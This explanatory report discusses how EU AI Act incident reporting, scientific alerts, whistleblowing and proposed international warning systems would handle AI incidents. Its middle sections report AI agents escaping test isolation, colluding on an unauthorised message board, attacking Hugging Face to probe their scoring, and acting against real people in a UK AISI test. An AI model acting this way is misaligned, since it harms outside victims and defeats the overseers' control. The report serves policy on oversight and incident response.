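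One idea from the call is that reports could indicate what was removed and whether it affected the conclusions. If a report noted that American officials had cut the section on nerve agents, for example, the AI Office could accept the cyber results and run its own test for chemical weapons.

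## Who watches for risks and responds to incidents

Tests can miss a danger, and people find new uses for a model after it is released. The AI Office therefore also relies on warnings from companies, scientists and whistleblowers. Safety institutes learn of risks mainly through their own tests and contacts, because they have no general right to be told about incidents.

### What providers must report

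Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories a deadline for their first report on each type of harm:

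| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank on 1 March and the provider finds out on 20 March, the first report is due by 25 March. A provider that paid little attention could therefore report later, so the Code also asks signatories to look for incidents, for example in media reports and research papers.

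The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in them. If the incident continues, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's end and must also analyse the cause.

Companies that have not signed the Code don't have these deadlines, but they still have to report without undue delay.

### Alerts from scientists and tips from employees

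The AI Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, for instance because its provider crossed the compute threshold without telling the Commission.

The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a point of contact at the provider. The Commission may then choose to use its powers to investigate, but it must inform the AI Board first. The Office must also tell the Board about any measures that follow. The Commission would therefore find it hard to quietly ignore an alert once the Board knew about it.

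The experts have no right of their own to see a model. They can study published research and open-weight models, and they can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if they need it for their work.

There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the panel had issued an alert. The Act does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so outsiders cannot rule one out. The AI Office already knew about the summer's escapes from test environments, so an alert about them would have been less useful than one about a danger that no company had reported.

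Employees may be the first to know about a danger. AP reported at the end of July that the Commission had launched a whistleblower tool for technology workers and a separate complaints tool for users. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But many employees of leading AI companies work in California, where the directive may not help them if they are fired. Employees might also hesitate to report an alarming internal test if they were unsure whether the Act covered it.

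### How institutes notice a risk

A safety institute can notice a danger through testing before it causes an incident. For example, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Repeated tests also show whether a behaviour is becoming more common, which is hard to learn from reports of single accidents.

Institutes also hear about problems from companies' engineers and from security services, such as the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain.

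These contacts work less well for incidents. If an AI agent hacked into a British hospital's computers, the hospital might call the police without realising that an AI was responsible. The developer might find out from its own records but could choose not to tell UK AISI. The institute would not learn of the attack from its own tests of the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

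Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. EU officials later said that OpenAI had informed the Commission before the incident became public. They presumably meant before OpenAI's part in it became public.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own reports the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

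Neither UK AISI nor CAISI produced any of the three reports. METR and Redwood Research have no legal powers over OpenAI, so they could investigate only with its cooperation. Their findings can still help other testers, for example by showing that agents meant to work alone may find a way to communicate.

The AI Office moved from informal talks to formal requests for information, but by early December the Commission had announced no finding against OpenAI.

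#### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

If the Code's incident rules applied, the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would have had five days to file its first report, counting from 20 July at the latest, so the report would have been due by 25 July. The duty to report had applied to new models since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

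But a company could argue that the Act's exclusion for research and development covers an agent in an internal evaluation, so the company had no duty to report the attack, however serious it was.

The Code offers some support for the Commission official's contrary reading, that a model comes under the Act if its escape affects the EU market. Signatories, including OpenAI, promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle. However, the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so if a court decided that the Act did not cover the model, the Commission could hardly fine OpenAI for missing a deadline in the Code.

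The type of harm could also cause a dispute, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cyberattacks as a separate harm. The Commission might have to show that the break-in caused a listed harm, such as serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It could avoid part of this argument by treating the Code's list as a fair guide to what the Act requires, but a provider might challenge that too.

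The exclusion protects companies' freedom to experiment, and the AI Office could not make use of a report on every failed test. But these reasons are much weaker once agents have attacked someone outside the company. On the narrow reading, a company would have to report an attack by a model on sale but not the same attack by its successor a week before launch, even though the victim would suffer just as much.

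### When an institute's own test goes wrong

In August 2026, UK AISI reported a similar problem in one of its own cyber evaluations, during which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Because a government institute ran the test, it did not have to wait for a company to tell it what had happened.

UK AISI could publish the case and tighten its own security, but it could not order Anthropic to change the model or require other testers to take the same precautions.

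The AI Office might have been able to do more. If selling Fable 5 in the EU brought the underlying model, which Mythos 5 also uses, under the Act, the Office could ask what Anthropic had known about this behaviour and whether the company had reduced the risk. After an evaluation, the Commission might order Anthropic to do more to reduce it. But UK AISI had no duty under the Act to tell the Office about the incident. Anthropic might have had such a duty, depending on when the incident happened and how much harm it did.

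In this case, UK AISI designed the test, ran it and wrote the report, so it was judging its own precautions. It deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result. In aviation, accident investigators are usually independent of both the airline and the regulator. Similar independence would make reports on AI incidents easier to trust, whether they come from an institute or a company.

### Who would get the next warning

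Since the summer, governments have proposed several ways to spread warnings faster. The proposals differ in who would be told about an incident, but none would let a safety institute order a remedy.

| Proposal | Who would receive a warning | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's network | A contact point in each member state | National authorities could protect networks; only the Commission could use the AI Act against the provider |
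| Finnish-Estonian response plan | Not yet specified | Not yet specified; for now, the same authorities as above |
| Finnish-Norwegian appeal | Governments, and perhaps a new international institution | Governments; the institution could bring them together |
| Paris declaration | Governments and companies that agree to share warnings | Companies could shut down their own models; governments could use their existing powers |

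#### Contact points and a response plan for the EU

In its October paper, Hungary called for a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model, caleaeuropeana.ro reports. If OpenAI's agents had attacked power companies in Poland and Romania, for example, the contact points could have alerted both countries at once. Authorities there could then have told operators what to look for, even without knowing which model was responsible.

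Such a network could also combine what victims and providers know. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, organisations in important sectors must send their national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. But a victim may not know where an unusual attack came from, and a provider may see that its agents have reached the internet without knowing whom they attacked. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. A contact point that received reports from both might have made the connection sooner.

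The network would depend on someone sending the first warning. The AI Office already receives reports from providers, so it could pass them on to the contact points. Companies would then not have to write to 27 governments during an emergency. The contact points might also be able to work with the EU's network of national cyber response teams, although those teams may know little about why an AI agent behaves as it does.

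Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, also thinks companies' voluntary promises are not enough. He wants governments to take over such initiatives, and says Europe would be far more effective acting together than as separate countries, according to Bede.

Finland and Estonia repeated their call for a common EU response to serious AI incidents around the Dublin summit, according to Boursorama (2026).

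A response plan would fill a gap, because the Code's reporting deadlines are too long for an emergency. Even if OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face the moment it began, it would have had until 16 July to send its first report, three days after the attack ended. A report sent that day would have helped the AI Office investigate, but too late to help anyone stop the agents.

The plan would have to settle who can declare an emergency, who contacts the provider at night and who tells the public. It could also include technical measures. On 1 December, Poland's Dariusz Standerski called for an automated response to cyber threats, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Automation would make sense against agents that can attack many targets at once, but a false alarm could disconnect services people need.

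The Commission would still have to act against the provider, and even its interim measures require a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act. In most emergencies the provider could stop its own agents before the Commission could write an order, so the plan should include a way to reach each large provider at any hour.

#### A body like the nuclear agency

The Finnish-Norwegian appeal of 21 September asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The US, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories listed in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), but the appeal is still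 open for signature.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews. The comparison is useful for incidents because the IAEA spreads information about nuclear accidents, while governments decide whether to evacuate people or restrict food. Under a convention agreed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a state must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk if it has a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders.

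AI incidents would be harder to verify from abroad than nuclear accidents. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, but an attack by an AI agent may look to its victims like an ordinary cyberattack. An international institution would therefore rely heavily on the developer's home government for information, and it would learn much less if the US did not take part.

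The appeal also ties the emergency meetings to models' capabilities rather than their past actions. States might meet because a new model could design a dangerous virus, but not because a weaker one had broken into dozens of companies. Shared incident reports could cover such break-ins if governments agreed on what to report.

#### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on testing and sharing warnings. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) supports rapid alert systems and the timely exchange of information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Warnings could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two groups. The signatories promised only to explore whether they needed a mechanism for this, so the declaration does not create a place to send warnings.

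In the declaration, developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control "including during training and internal use", which goes further than the AI Act's rules. That would cover an escape like the one in July, whatever the Act's exclusion for research means. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks. An employee in California might be able to use a foreign channel, but the promise would not bind the US government, which did not sign.

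Sources disagree about who signed. Government.nl lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both count six countries and ten companies. The three extra governments on the Dutch list, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, all attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). They may have signed later, or the Dutch government may have included them by mistake.

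Whether Britain signed matters because the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and build a shared public repository. If it did, these commitments presumably apply to UK AISI. The EU is on neither list, although France, Finland and the Netherlands are. The AI Office could read the repository, but the Commission has not promised to contribute to it.

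OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration, while Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law expert at the University of Ottawa, agrees with the declaration's content but doubts that it will work without regulators to follow up.

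His objection is strongest in countries without an AI regulator. In the EU, the AI Office could respond to a warning by asking questions or evaluating the model, if the Act covers that model. The Office could not enforce the promise to shut down a model during training, but it could ask a company that made the promise how its shutdown mechanism works.

The declaration also mentions sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses, such as agents that leave a test environment but attack nobody. A week later, the Commission's science and ethics advisers recommended learning from near misses, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The AI Act requires reporting only after a serious incident. If companies told each other and the AI Office about an escape that did no harm, other companies might fix the same weakness before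 their own agents harmed anyone.
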